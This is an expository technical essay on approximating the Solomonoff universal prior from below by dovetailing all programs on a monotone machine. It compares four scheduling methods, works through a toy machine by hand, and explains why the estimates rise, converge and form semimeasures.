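# Approximating the Solomonoff Prior from Below by Running All Programs

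## What is being estimated, and what counts as an estimate

The Solomonoff prior assigns a probability to every finite string of zeros and ones before any data are observed. Ray Solomonoff devised it around 1960 as a general answer to the problem of induction, which is how to reason from what has been observed to what has not. It is part of algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the computer programs that produce it. No program can calculate the prior exactly, but a computer can run all programs side by side and keep a tally of their output that rises towards the true value as the computer runs.

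A predictor receives a stream of bits one at a time and, before each bit, assigns a probability to 0 and a probability to 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that classification, regression and everyday questions about tomorrow's weather can all take this form.

Assigning a probability to every finite string is enough to define a predictor. Let M(x) be the probability that a sequence begins with the string x, and let xa be x followed by the bit a. Once x has been seen, the probability that a comes next is M(xa)/M(x), so the predictions depend entirely on the choice of M. Giving each of the 2^n strings of length n the same probability is the most even-handed choice, but it is useless for prediction because the ratio is then 1/2 for every x, even when x is a thousand 1s in a row.

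A predictor is usually expected to learn computable patterns, meaning infinite sequences that some program can print bit by bit, such as all 1s or the binary digits of π. In the critical survey *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg defines a universally reliable predictor as one whose probability for the bit that actually comes next tends to 1 on every such sequence. The definition extends to probabilistic sources. If a program can compute the source's probabilities, the predictor's probabilities should converge to them. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, combines the two cases in a sequence of decimal digits where every other digit is taken from π and the rest are random. A predictor built on the Solomonoff prior comes to give each possible digit a probability of about one tenth at the random positions, and the correct digit a probability close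 to one at the π positions.

### Programs, machines and coin flips

A string x is a prefix of a string y if y begins with x. The prefixes of 011 are the empty string, 0, 01 and 011 itself.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with finitely many internal states and an unlimited tape for memory, and such machines can emulate computers of any known design. The Solomonoff prior uses a type with restricted input and output, called a monotone machine. It reads input bits in one direction, writes output bits in one direction, and has a separate work tape that it can write on and erase freely. At each step it may read an input bit, write an output bit, do both, or do neither. It can never erase its output, so further input can extend the output but not change what is already there. The machine does not need to halt; a program that writes the digits of π, for example, runs forever. A program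 here is the stream of input bits, and its length is the number of bits the machine has read so far.

A universal monotone machine U can imitate every other monotone machine. For each machine T there is a finite string r, in effect an emulator for T, such that for any input p, U writes exactly the same output on reading r followed by p as T writes on reading p.

Now fix a string x. A finite string p is a minimal program for x if U, having read p and nothing beyond it, writes output that begins with x, while no shorter prefix of p is enough. "Minimal" does not mean "shortest", as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) stresses in its own definition. Every non-empty string has infinitely many minimal programs, some of them enormously long. What they share is that each one stops at the bit that completed the job. The universal prior is the sum over all of them:

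M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over the minimal programs p for x,

where |p| is the length of p.

M(x) is the probability that a universal monotone machine U, given fair coin flips as input, writes something that begins with x. The chance that the first |p| flips spell out a program p is 2^(−|p|). No minimal program for x is a prefix of another, so no sequence of flips can begin with two of them, and their probabilities add up to M(x). Short programs contribute most of the probability because a given 20-bit program turns up about once in a million trials, and a given 30-bit program about once in a billion.

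A toy machine, though far from universal, illustrates the sum. If its first input bit is 0, it writes 0s forever and reads nothing more. If its first two bits are 10, it writes 01 and then nothing more. If they are 11, it copies all further input to the output. The minimal programs for the string 0 are then 0, 10 and 110, so its sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. The string 1 has only the minimal program 111, so its sum is 1/8.

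### Weight that goes missing

The toy probabilities add up to one at each length up to two, but fall short at length three. The string 01 has two minimal programs, 10 and 1101, so its probability is 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. Its continuations, 010 and 011, have one copying program each, with weight 1/32, so their probabilities total only 1/16. The missing 1/4 is the weight of the program 10, which writes 01 and then nothing more.

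A measure gives the empty string weight 1, and the weights it gives x0 and x1 add up to the weight of x. It is an ordinary probability distribution over infinite sequences. A semimeasure gives the empty string weight at most 1, and the weights of x0 and x1 add up to at most the weight of x. M is a semimeasure but not a measure. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) points out that, for every x, some programs print x and then either halt or run forever without printing another symbol. These programs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1).

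How to interpret the loss, if it means anything at all, is a matter of taste. The tutorial *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* interprets it as the probability that the sequence ends, as it would if the universe stopped. Sterkenburg doubts this and takes the semimeasure to be mainly a formal necessity, since a possible end of the world could be encoded in the bits like any other event. Under either interpretation, the loss matters in practice to anyone approximating M, because a program that has written nothing for a while may have finished or may be about to write again.

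### Three grades of approximation

M(x) is a real number, and a program can output only finitely many of its digits. "Approximating" it can mean several things, some much stronger than others.

A function is computable if some program takes x and a requested precision, returns a value accurate to that precision, and halts. The value therefore comes with a known margin of error.

A function is lower semicomputable if some program, given any input, produces rational estimates that never decrease and converge to the function's value. The program need not give a bound on the remaining error. The estimates are like a naturalist's list of the species in a forest, which only grows and eventually includes every species, though the naturalist can't tell from the list when it is complete.

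The weakest grade is limit computability. A quantity is limit computable if some program's estimates converge to it, though they may rise and fall on the way. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare such a program to an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any time and take the current answer, which will be good if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

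Terminology for the three grades varies (Hutter's 2005 paper uses "estimable", "enumerable" and "approximable"). A function is computable if one can compute both estimates that rise to its value and estimates that fall to it, because one can run both until they differ by less than the desired precision. M has the rising estimates. A program counts towards M(x) once it has written x, and its contribution is never removed because it cannot erase its output. However, M has no computable upper estimates that fall to its value.

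Questions of this kind lead back to the halting problem, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program gets this right in every case. If one did, we could write a second program that takes the text of any program, uses the first to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite, looping if the answer is yes and halting if it is no. Given its own text, the second program would halt exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction. Running a program can confirm that it halts but never that it won't. A halting oracle is an imagined device that always answers the question correctly. A function is computable relative to an oracle A if a machine that can query A while running can compute it. Leike and Hutter use such machines to sort functions by difficulty. The limit computable functions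 are the hardest that an ordinary machine can approach, and anything above them needs some form of halting oracle.

### Why this prior is worth the trouble

The reason for preferring M to other priors is an inequality. Take any monotone machine T, and let ν(x) be the probability that T writes output beginning with x when its input is coin flips. With probability 2^(−|r|) the first flips into U spell out the emulator r for T, and from then on U does whatever T would do. Hence, as Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, derive it,

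M(x) ≥ 2^(−|r|) · ν(x) for every x.

M dominates a semimeasure ν if there is a constant c > 0 such that M(x) ≥ c·ν(x) for every string x. Monotone machines fed with coin flips produce exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, so M dominates all of these, including every computable measure.

Dominance translates directly into a guarantee about prediction. The log loss of a predictor on the data x is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to x, which equals the sum of its losses bit by bit. The regret of M against ν is the loss of M minus the loss of ν:

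−log M(x) + log ν(x) = log( ν(x) / M(x) )

≤ log( ν(x) / (c·ν(x)) ) = log(1/c).

With logarithms to base 2 and c = 2^(−|r|), the bound is the length of the emulator in bits, and it applies to the total loss over a sequence of any length. If the emulator for another predictor's machine is 500 bits long, then after a million observations M's total loss is at most 500 bits more than that predictor's, or 0.0005 bits per observation.

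It follows that M succeeds on computable patterns. If a program of k bits prints the sequence, then M gives every prefix of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−k), and its total loss never exceeds k bits. Each time M gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most k times. Hutter proves a finer bound on the shortfall, the amount by which M's probability for the correct bit is less than 1. The squared shortfalls, summed over all time, total at most about 0.35 times the length of the shortest program for the sequence, so the shortfalls must shrink to zero. Solomonoff proved a bound of the same type in 1978 for data from any computable measure.

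These bounds have a hidden constant that depends on the choice of U. For any two universal machines, each prior is at least a fixed positive multiple of the other, and *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that the field usually concludes the choice is largely insignificant. Sterkenburg is less comfortable with that conclusion, with good reason. For any given string, two universal machines can be chosen to assign it probabilities in any ratio, and for any two such priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. The guarantee may therefore be of very little use on short data, but it becomes more useful as the data grow long relative to the programs the machines need to emulate each other.

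M is compared with the lower semicomputable semimeasures because it belongs to that class and dominates every member of it. Hutter found that no such dominating member exists under the neighbouring stricter and looser computability requirements. No computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures, and no limit computable semimeasure dominates all limit computable measures. Of the classes Hutter compared, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest that anything approximable can dominate.

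### Solomonoff and Levin

At the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, Solomonoff raised the problem of continuing a sequence. John McCarthy wondered whether, if a machine printed the observed part and then kept going, the rest of its output could be taken as a reasonable extrapolation. Gács and Vitányi report that the participants did not take the idea further at the workshop.

Solomonoff's technical report of 1960 gave a string the probability 2^(−n) if its shortest description had n bits. The report used ordinary Turing machines, with markers to show where the input ended. There are 2^n inputs of length n, so each length contributes a total weight of 1 and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Solomonoff worked around this with an extra factor that shrank with length. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) set out four models of induction, one of them a Bayesian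 scheme with prior probabilities that depend on the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. Solomonoff thought the first model was probably equivalent to the other three, and wrote in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented".

Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, supplied the rigorous formalism. He heard about Solomonoff's work from Kolmogorov and found it hard to follow because it was informal. Levin developed his own framework from questions about complexity and randomness, not as a reply to Solomonoff. It appeared in a survey by Zvonkin and Levin (1970), *The Complexity of Finite Objects*. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) reproduces a letter to Kolmogorov in which Levin names that survey as the place where the universal semicomputable measure was introduced. Solomonoff welcomed the new formalism, but it bothered him that the universal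 prior was no longer a true measure, and he kept arguing for a correction that would make it one.

The clearest early statement is in Levin's 1971 doctoral thesis, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*. It defines a "process" (a monotone machine) as a computable map from strings to strings in which extending the input can only extend the output. A semi-computable measure is the distribution of a process's outputs on random input. No computable measure dominates all computable measures, which Levin gave as one reason for introducing this wider class. The thesis also proves that a distribution is a semi-computable measure exactly when it has computable estimates that never decrease and converge to it. Half of the proof constructs these estimates by running the process for t steps on every input of length at most t. The estimate for x is the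 share of random inputs that have already led to output beginning with x.

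## Running every program at once: how to divide the time

Levin's construction runs the machine on many inputs for a limited time each. If it ran each program to its end before starting the next, a program that never halts would block all the later ones. On the toy machine described earlier, for example, a program that starts with 0 writes 0s forever. A computer that began with the program 0 and waited for it to finish would never run another program, so its estimate for the string 1 would stay at zero, though the true value is 1/8.

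All the programs can be run by dovetailing, which means running a few steps of one program, then a few of another, and returning to each of them again and again. Giving each program only a fixed number of steps would lose every program that needs longer. Programs that never halt can't be left out, because they count towards M too.

### One condition, one limit

A schedule is a rule that determines which program runs next. Its only requirement is fairness, which means that for every program and every number s, the program eventually gets its s-th step. The programs don't need equal shares of the time, since a program that gets one step in every billion still eventually gets any given number of steps.

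All fair schedules lead to the same M(x). A minimal program p for x writes x after some finite number of steps. A fair schedule eventually reaches that step and adds p's weight, 2^(−|p|), to the tally for x. A program that never writes x is never counted. Two fair schedules therefore count the same programs in a different order, and the order doesn't affect a sum of positive terms.

The same argument shows that the estimates converge. Some finite set of programs supplies all but 0.001 of the sum M(x). Once the schedule has run each of them far enough, the estimate is within 0.001 of M(x) and stays there. The choice of schedule affects only how long this takes, which is why *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) can use dovetailing without specifying a schedule.

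### Four schedules

Schedules (a) and (b) work through a list of finite bit strings. If the machine tries to read past the end of its string, that run pauses, and runs on longer strings that begin with the same bits continue from that point.

Schedule (a) raises the length limit and the time limit together.

```
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...
    for every bit string p of length at most n
        run p from the beginning for n steps
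```

Levin's thesis uses this schedule. Gregory Chaitin's book *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* describes it for a related number, Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts when its input is random. The schedule's estimates are easy to interpret. The machine reads at most one bit per step, so strings of n bits cover everything that can happen in n steps, and the stage-n estimate is exactly the probability that the machine writes x within n steps. But the number of strings doubles at every stage.

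Running only the first s strings on the list at stage s, for s steps each, avoids the doubling. Stage 1,000 then takes a million steps. Purcell, Li and Cubitt (2024) use this method in *Chaitin Phase Transition*, where they need approximations to Ω for a model of a quantum material that changes phase at an uncomputable point.

Schedule (b) is a round robin. It admits one new program per round and picks up each program where it left off.

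```
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...
    for k = 1 to n
        run the k-th program for one more step
```

Round n has n steps, so each program gets 1/n of that round's time. This share shrinks towards zero as more programs join.

Schedule (c) gives each program a fixed share of the running time. With two programs, each gets half the time and takes twice as long as it would alone. Infinitely many programs cannot all have the same positive share, and the introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* concludes that the time must be divided unequally. A program prefix of length n gets a fraction 2^(−n) of the time.

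```
for i = 1, 2, 3, ...
    for every program prefix p of length at most i
        run p from the beginning for 2^(i − |p|) steps
```

A prefix of length n must share its 2^(−n) of the time with all its extensions. For example, the prefix 10 has a quarter of the time, and if the machine reads a third bit, 100 and 101 each get an eighth out of that quarter. If every string had a separate share instead, the 2^n strings of each length n would take up all the time by themselves. At any moment, each running prefix consists of exactly the bits the machine has read so far, and no running prefix is a prefix of another.

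The shares of these prefixes therefore add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, as do the weights of minimal programs. Bédard (2025) proves the inequality in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*.

Schedule (d) comes from *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) and needs no list. It starts a single simulation of the machine with no input. Whenever the machine tries to read an input bit, the schedule forks the run into two copies, one for each value of the bit, and gives each copy half the time. The version below allots a fixed number of steps, then restarts with twice as many.

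```
explore(machine, budget):
    while budget is at least 1
        run the machine for one step and subtract 1 from budget
        if the machine asks for an input bit
            explore(a copy that receives 0, budget/2)
            explore(a copy that receives 1, budget/2)
            return

for T = 2, 4, 8, ...
    explore(a fresh machine, T)
```

A branch's share of the time is halved with each bit it reads, so after n bits it gets 2^(−n) of the time, as in schedule (c). Nobody has to assign the shares or know beforehand which strings the machine will read to the end. Ebtekar and colleagues first apply the method to a single predictor that uses random bits, and then to all programs at once.

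The toy machine, for example, reads a bit straight away, so the run splits into branches 0 and 1, each with half the time. Branch 0 never splits again, but branch 1 reads a second bit and splits into 10 and 11, each with a quarter of the total time. Branch 10 never splits again, while branch 11, the copying program, splits at every further bit.

Schedule (a) is far more wasteful than forking on the same machine. By stage 10, its list has 1,023 strings that begin with 0. They differ only in bits that the machine never reads, so the computer runs the same computation 1,023 times. Forking runs it once, because a branch splits only when the machine reads a new bit.

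### What each schedule costs

Suppose a 10-bit program writes something at its 1,000th step. A schedule's running time is the total number of steps, over all programs, that the computer executes before it reaches that step.

Schedule (a) does not allow any program 1,000 steps until stage 1,000, and the 999 stages before that take about 2 × 10^304 steps.

Under schedule (b), the total number of steps the computer must execute to bring a program to a given step depends on the program's place in the list. If the list starts with the empty string and is ordered by length, the 10-bit strings occupy places 1,024 to 2,047. The last of them starts in round 2,047 and runs its 1,000th step in round 3,046. By the end of that round, the computer has executed 1 + 2 + … + 3,046 steps, or about 4.6 million.

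Under schedule (c), a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of all steps, so it reaches its 1,000th step after about 1,000 × 1,024, or 1.0 million, steps in total.

| Schedule | Cost of step 1,000 | Cost of step 1,000,000 | Growth with running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) all strings up to length n, n steps each | about 10^304 | about 10^301,036 | exponential |
| (b) round robin | about 4.6 million | about 5 × 10^11 | quadratic |
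| (c) time shares | about 1.0 million | about 1.0 × 10^9 | linear |
| (d) forking | at most about 1.0 million | at most about 1.0 × 10^9 | linear |

Running a program for 1,000 steps takes less than five times as much total computation with the round robin as with time shares. For a million steps, it takes about 500 times as much. The round robin needs at least s rounds to take a program to step s, and the rounds keep getting longer, so the total computation grows roughly as s²/2. With a fixed share, it grows in proportion to s.

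The figures for forking are upper limits because a branch has a larger share of the time before it has read all its bits. If a program reads five bits at the start and the other five after step 900, each of its first 900 steps takes 32 steps of total running time, and each of its last 100 takes 1,024. The total is about 131,000 steps.

The table leaves out the work of restarting programs and the work of storing paused programs and finding them again. The pseudocode for (c) and (d) starts over each time the budget doubles, which at most doubles the total because the earlier budgets add up to less than the last one. Restarts add proportionally more work when the stages grow slowly. In the scheme of Purcell and colleagues, the last 10-bit string first runs at stage 2,047. That stage takes 4.2 million steps by itself, but all the stages up to that point take 2.9 billion.

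Dividing time evenly is slow for long programs, since every extra bit doubles the number of steps needed. A 500-bit program reaches step 1,000 only after about 3 × 10^153 steps. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* says this factor "somewhat limits the applicability" of the method, which understates the problem. But no schedule that treats programs of equal length alike can do much better. There are 1,024 programs of 10 bits, and if their runs have little in common, running all of them to step 1,000 takes about a million steps in any order.

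### From optimal search to all computable universes

The idea of giving each program a share of the time comes from work on search problems, where checking a proposed answer is quick but finding one may be slow. One example is matching the points of two networks so that their connections agree. Levin announced in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a small added term. The two-page paper gives neither the algorithm nor a proof.

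In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, an article based on a 2021 talk, Levin recalls that Kolmogorov was not impressed by the optimal search. Kolmogorov was more interested in Levin's other finding, that some search problems are universal, meaning that all the others reduce to them. In 1972 Levin was in trouble with the Soviet authorities, and friends advised him to publish everything while he still could. Kolmogorov agreed to let him include the optimal search.

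The method itself appears in Levin's 1984 article *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*. It tries candidate answers in order of Kt, which is the length of a program that produces the candidate plus the logarithm of its running time. This amounts to dividing the time among programs according to their length. A program of l bits that needs t steps and gets 2^(−l) of the time finishes after 2^l · t steps in total. With logarithms to base 2, that is 2^(l + log t), so the method finds every candidate with Kt up to k within about 2^k steps. The machine in the article also receives the bits of its program on request, as in schedule (d).

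Levin doubts that the constant factor must be enormous. In the 2021 talk, he suggests that a machine whose programs waste very few bits could keep the factor small, and that human brains may contain such a machine, though he adds that this is "just a feeling".

A search ends when it finds a correct answer, but an approximation to M has no answer to look for, so it can drop the test and keep running. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997) uses dovetailing this way in a thought experiment about a short program that computes every computable universe. This program runs the first program on its list at every second step, the second at every second one of the remaining steps, and so on.

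This schedule is fair, and the total number of steps it needs grows only linearly with a program's running time, but the constant factor can be very large. The k-th program on the list gets a 2^(−k) share of the steps, which depends on its place on the list and not on its length. On the list of bit strings used above, the last 10-bit program is in place 2,047, so it would reach its 1,000th step after about 10^619 total steps, far later than under schedule (a).

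Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) calls that schedule SIMPLE and replaces it with FAST, which is Levin's search without the test. FAST is the phase-by-phase version of schedule (c). It produces each computable sequence as quickly as the fastest program for that sequence, up to a constant factor. Schmidhuber also writes the universal prior M(x) as the limit, as i grows, of the total weight of the programs that write x in phase i of FAST. The paper defines a different prior, which favours fast programs, using a procedure that halves the remaining time at each input bit, as schedule (d) does, but follows only one branch, which it picks by a coin toss.

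### How an unfair schedule fails

Deleting programs to save memory can make a schedule unfair. Suppose the computer deletes any program that has written nothing for a million steps. A program that calculates for two million steps before it writes its first bit will then never contribute to the estimate. The estimates still rise, stay below M(x) and converge, but their limit may be less than M(x).

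On the toy machine, if the schedule never runs the program 10, the estimate for the string 01 settles at 1/16 instead of 5/16, and the estimate for 0 settles at 5/8 instead of 7/8. These wrong values still form a semimeasure, so a consistency check would not detect the error. Watching for estimates that have stopped changing does not help either, because estimates can also stay the same for a very long time under a fair schedule.

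There is no table of correct values for a universal machine, so the only safeguard is to prove beforehand that the schedule is fair. The proof is short for these four schedules. If a program has read n bits by its s-th step, schedule (a) runs that step by stage n or stage s, whichever is later. Schedule (b) runs it in round k + s − 1, where k is the program's place on the list. Schedules (c) and (d) run it once the budget reaches 2^n · s steps.

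## Turning the runs into estimates that only rise

A fair schedule gives every program as many steps as it needs. To turn these runs into estimates, the computer keeps a tally for each string x, starting at zero. When a branch that has read n bits first completes the output x, the computer adds 2^(−n) to the tally for x. Leike and Hutter give this rule as the intuitive reason why M is lower semicomputable. The tally after stage t is the stage estimate M_t(x).

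A branch is the machine's run on one choice of the bits it has read so far. The n in the rule is the number of bits the machine had read when it wrote the last bit of x, so bits it reads later don't count. If a branch reads five bits, writes 0, reads three more bits and writes 1, it adds 1/32 to the tally for 0 and later 1/256 to the tally for 01. Each written bit leads to exactly one addition, to the tally for the output up to and including that bit.

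The word "first" matters because a branch can fork after it has written x. In the example, the three extra bits split the branch into eight, all with output that begins with 0. These eight add nothing to the tally for 0, since the 1/32 already includes them.

The running totals are simpler to keep for prefix machines, on which each halting program produces a single finite output and no halting program is a prefix of another. Vitányi (2012) gives the procedure in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*. Q(x) starts at 0 for every x. In stage k, the computer executes step k − j of program j, and whenever a program p halts with output x, it adds 2^(−|p|) to Q(x). A program that halts with output 00 counts once, towards 00 only. On a monotone machine, the same output counts first towards 0 and then towards 00, and a program that never stops writing keeps counting towards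 longer strings.

### A machine small enough to work by hand

The toy machine from the earlier sections has no slow programs, so this section uses a different one. It behaves in one of five ways, depending on how its input begins.

| Input begins with | Probability | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | copies each further input bit to the output |
| 10 | 1/4 | writes 0 forever |
| 110 | 1/8 | writes 0101… forever |
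| 1110 | 1/16 | loops forever without writing |
| 1111 | 1/16 | idles until step 100, writes 0 at step 101 and again at step 102, then stops |

Reading or writing a bit takes one step. Stage t gives every branch t steps. The machine is not universal, but the procedure would be the same on a universal machine.

| Stage | What happens at this step | Estimate for 0 | for 1 | for 00 | for 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
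| 1–2 | every branch is still reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 00 and 10 write 0; 01 writes 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 110 writes 0; 10 writes its second 0 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 5 | 000 completes 00; 001 and 110 complete 01 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 6–100 | nothing new for these four strings | 5/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 101 | 1111 writes 0 | 11/16 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 102 onwards | 1111 writes its second 0 | 11/16 | 1/4 | 7/16 | 1/4 |

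At step 3, the copying branches write the bit they have just read, so branch 00 writes 0 and branch 01 writes 1. Branch 10 writes its first 0. Each of these three branches has read two bits, so each adds 1/4 to the estimate for the string it has written. The string 0 therefore gets 1/4 twice, from branches 00 and 10.

At step 4, branch 110 writes its first 0 after reading three bits, which raises the estimate for 0 by 1/8. Branch 10 writes a second 0, which adds 1/4 to the estimate for 00 but nothing to the estimate for 0, which already includes this branch's 1/4. The copying branches read another bit at step 4 and write it at step 5. Branch 000 then completes 00 and adds 1/8 to its estimate. Branches 001, which is also copying, and 110 each add 1/8 to the estimate for 01.

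None of the four estimates changes for the next 95 steps. Branch 10 writes another zero at each step, but these zeros all count towards longer strings. Branches 1110 and 1111 have written nothing so far, so their outputs are identical. Then 1111 writes its two zeros. The first adds 1/16 to the estimate for the string 0, and the second adds 1/16 to the estimate for 00.

The final estimates for 0 and 1 add up to 15/16. The missing 1/16 is the weight of the silent loop. At step 3 the missing weight was 1/4, the weight of all programs that begin with 11, and three quarters of it was later added to the estimates.

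### Why the estimates never fall

Each infinite sequence of coin flips is the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1. The sequences that begin with 10 fill the interval from 1/2 to 3/4, those that begin with 110 fill the interval from 3/4 to 7/8, and in general the sequences that begin with p fill an interval of length 2^(−|p|).

Let S_t(x) be the set of coin-flip sequences on which the machine has written x, and possibly more, by stage t. The tally M_t(x) is the total length of this set, which is the probability that the machine has written x by stage t when fed coin flips.

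The machine cannot erase its output, so every sequence in S_t(x) is also in S_{t+1}(x). This means the set's length cannot decrease as t grows, and M_t(x) ≤ M_{t+1}(x).

The proof would fail for a machine that could revise what it had written. Suppose a branch has read three bits, writes 0, and later replaces the 0 with a 1. The computer has added 1/8 to its estimate for the string 0 and must now subtract it. Schmidhuber studies machines that may edit their output as long as it only moves forward in dictionary order. One of the procedures for them contains this subtraction, so the estimate for a given output rises and falls. For these machines, the estimate of the probability that the output reaches x or anything after x in dictionary order still only rises. The probability of one particular output is the difference between two probabilities of this kind, which makes it limit computable.

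Estimates that only rise can also confirm inequalities. Gács defines a function f as lower semicomputable if a program can list all true statements of the form r < f(x), where r is a rational number, and notes that this agrees with the definition by rising estimates. On the toy machine, stage 101 confirms that M(0) is greater than 0.65, because the estimate at that stage is 11/16, or 0.6875. The statement that M(0) is greater than 0.7 is false, so no stage confirms it, but the tally by itself never refutes it either.

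### Why the estimates converge to M(x)

An estimate that only rises might still level off below its target, as the estimates from an unfair schedule do. The proof that the estimates in this section converge to M(x) has two parts, an upper bound and a lower bound.

The upper part is short. Every sequence in S_t(x) really does lead the machine to write x, so M_t(x) is never greater than M(x).

The lower part is the argument already given for fair schedules, with any margin ε > 0 in place of 0.001. Some finite number of minimal programs for x have a total weight greater than M(x) − ε. Let T be the largest number of steps that any of them takes to complete x. If stage t gives every branch t steps, stage T has counted them all, and hence

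M(x) − ε < M_T(x) ≤ M(x).

Since the estimates never fall, every later estimate lies in the same range. Under another fair schedule, T is the first stage by which each of these programs has run for the required number of steps.

The proof must restrict itself to finitely many programs because a universal machine has infinitely many minimal programs for each non-empty string, with no longest running time among them. No single stage can count them all, so M_t(x) is always strictly less than M(x) on such a machine. The toy machine reaches the exact value 11/16 at step 101 only because the string 0 has four minimal programs there (00, 10, 110 and 1111). The proof also gives no way to calculate T, since that would require knowing which programs carry the weight and how long they take.

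Each string's estimate converges at its own rate. In t steps the machine writes at most t bits, so every string longer than t still has an estimate of 0, even though some of these strings have probabilities well above 0. On the toy machine, branch 10 gives a string of 1,000 zeros a probability of at least 1/4, but it doesn't write the thousandth zero until step 1,002, and the estimate is 0 until then. However late the computer stops, the estimate for some string of zeros is at least 1/4 too low.

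### Every stage is a semimeasure

The estimates from any one stage are consistent with each other. A run that has written x0 has also written x, and no run can have written both x0 and x1. So S_t(x0) and S_t(x1) are two parts of S_t(x) that do not overlap, and

M_t(x0) + M_t(x1) ≤ M_t(x).

The estimate for the empty string is 1 from the start, because every output begins with the empty string. M_t is therefore a semimeasure at every stage, even while it is still a very poor approximation to M.

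It is also computable, because a stage involves finitely many branches and finitely many written bits. Each estimate is therefore a finite sum of powers of 1/2, and all but finitely many strings have the estimate 0. The computer should store the estimates as exact fractions. Double-precision arithmetic rounds 1/2 + 2^(−60) to 1/2, so very small contributions added one at a time would all disappear, however many there were.

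The inequality holds only between estimates from the same stage. On the toy machine, the estimate for the string 0 is 0 at stage 2, while the estimate for 00 is 1/4 at stage 4. Comparing these two numbers would make 0 seem less probable than its own continuation, 00.

The loss at x, M_t(x) − M_t(x0) − M_t(x1), can rise as well as fall. For the string 0 on the toy machine, it is 1/2 at stage 3, 3/8 at stage 4 and zero from stage 5 to stage 100. It rises to 1/16 at stage 101, when branch 1111 has written its first 0 but not its second, and returns to zero a step later. Differences and ratios of rising estimates can move in both directions, and prediction requires a ratio.

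At any stage, the loss includes all runs that have written x but nothing further, whether or not they will write more later. In the limit, only the runs that never write more remain. The toy machine loses 1/16 at the start, because 1110 loops without writing anything, and another 1/16 after 00, because branch 1111 stops there. The limits are 7/16 for 00, 5/16 for 000 and 1/16 for 001.

### Counting the same coin flips twice

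The easiest mistake with the counting rule is to add weight for a program and again for its extensions. This is likely under schedule (a) of the previous section, which runs the machine on every bit string up to a given length. On the toy machine, the run on 10 writes 0, and so do the runs on 100 and 101, because the machine never reads their third bit. Adding 1/4 for 10 and then 1/8 each for 100 and 101 counts the same coin flips twice.

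Longer strings make the error worse. The four strings of length four that begin with 10 each have a weight of 1/16, so together they add another 1/4. The eight of length five add 1/4 again, as does every longer length, so the sum is infinite. If each string that writes 0 gets its full weight, the supposed probability of the string 0 is 1 at stage 3, 7/4 at stage 4 and 61.75 at stage 100. The correct values are 1/2, 5/8 and 5/8.

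The same problem exists for machines that halt, and the usual solution there is to require that no valid program be a prefix of another. Vitányi remarks that the weights of all halting programs add up to at most 1 on a prefix machine, by Kraft's inequality, but to infinity on an ordinary universal machine. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) finds that adding an end marker to each program does not avoid the need for this restriction. If the machine accepts further input after the marker as part of a new program, the sum may again exceed 1. If it rejects all such input, no valid program is a prefix of another, which is the same restriction.

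A monotone machine cannot forbid extensions altogether, because the copying program has to keep reading in order to keep writing. On the toy machine, 00 is a minimal program for the string 0, and its extension 000 is a minimal program for the string 00. Both count, but towards different strings. The computer therefore has to prevent double counting separately for each x.

The definition of M admits only minimal programs. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) treats a program whose output begins with x as minimal if removing its last bit leaves a program whose output does not begin with x. For the output 0, the program 100 is not minimal because 10 already produces 0. The program 10 is minimal because the machine writes nothing when it has only a 1 to read.

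This works as a definition, but a computer can't always apply it immediately, because a shorter program that hasn't written x yet may still do so.

### When a long program turns up before its own prefix

Recording which bits the machine has read mostly solves the problem. A run on 101 that writes 0 after reading only 10 counts as the program 10, with weight 1/4. Sometimes, however, the computer has only the input string and the output. Levin's thesis, for instance, defines a process as a map from input strings to output strings, and the output for a long input may take less time to calculate than the output for a shorter one. A fair schedule may also reach the longer string first.

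Suppose the computer finds that 101 yields x and adds 1/8 to the tally. Later it finds that 10 yields x too. The correct tally is now 1/4. Adding the full 1/4 for 10 would raise the tally to 3/8, which is too high, while ignoring 10 because the computer has already counted 101 would leave it at 1/8, which is too low.

The remedy is to measure the union of the input sets, which contains every coin-flip sequence that begins with at least one of the strings found so far. This is easy because the intervals of two strings are either separate or nested, a fact Bédard uses to prove Kraft's inequality. They are nested only if one string is a prefix of the other. For example, the interval for 101 runs from 5/8 to 3/4 and lies inside the interval for 10, which runs from 1/2 to 3/4, so their union is the interval for 10, with length 1/4.

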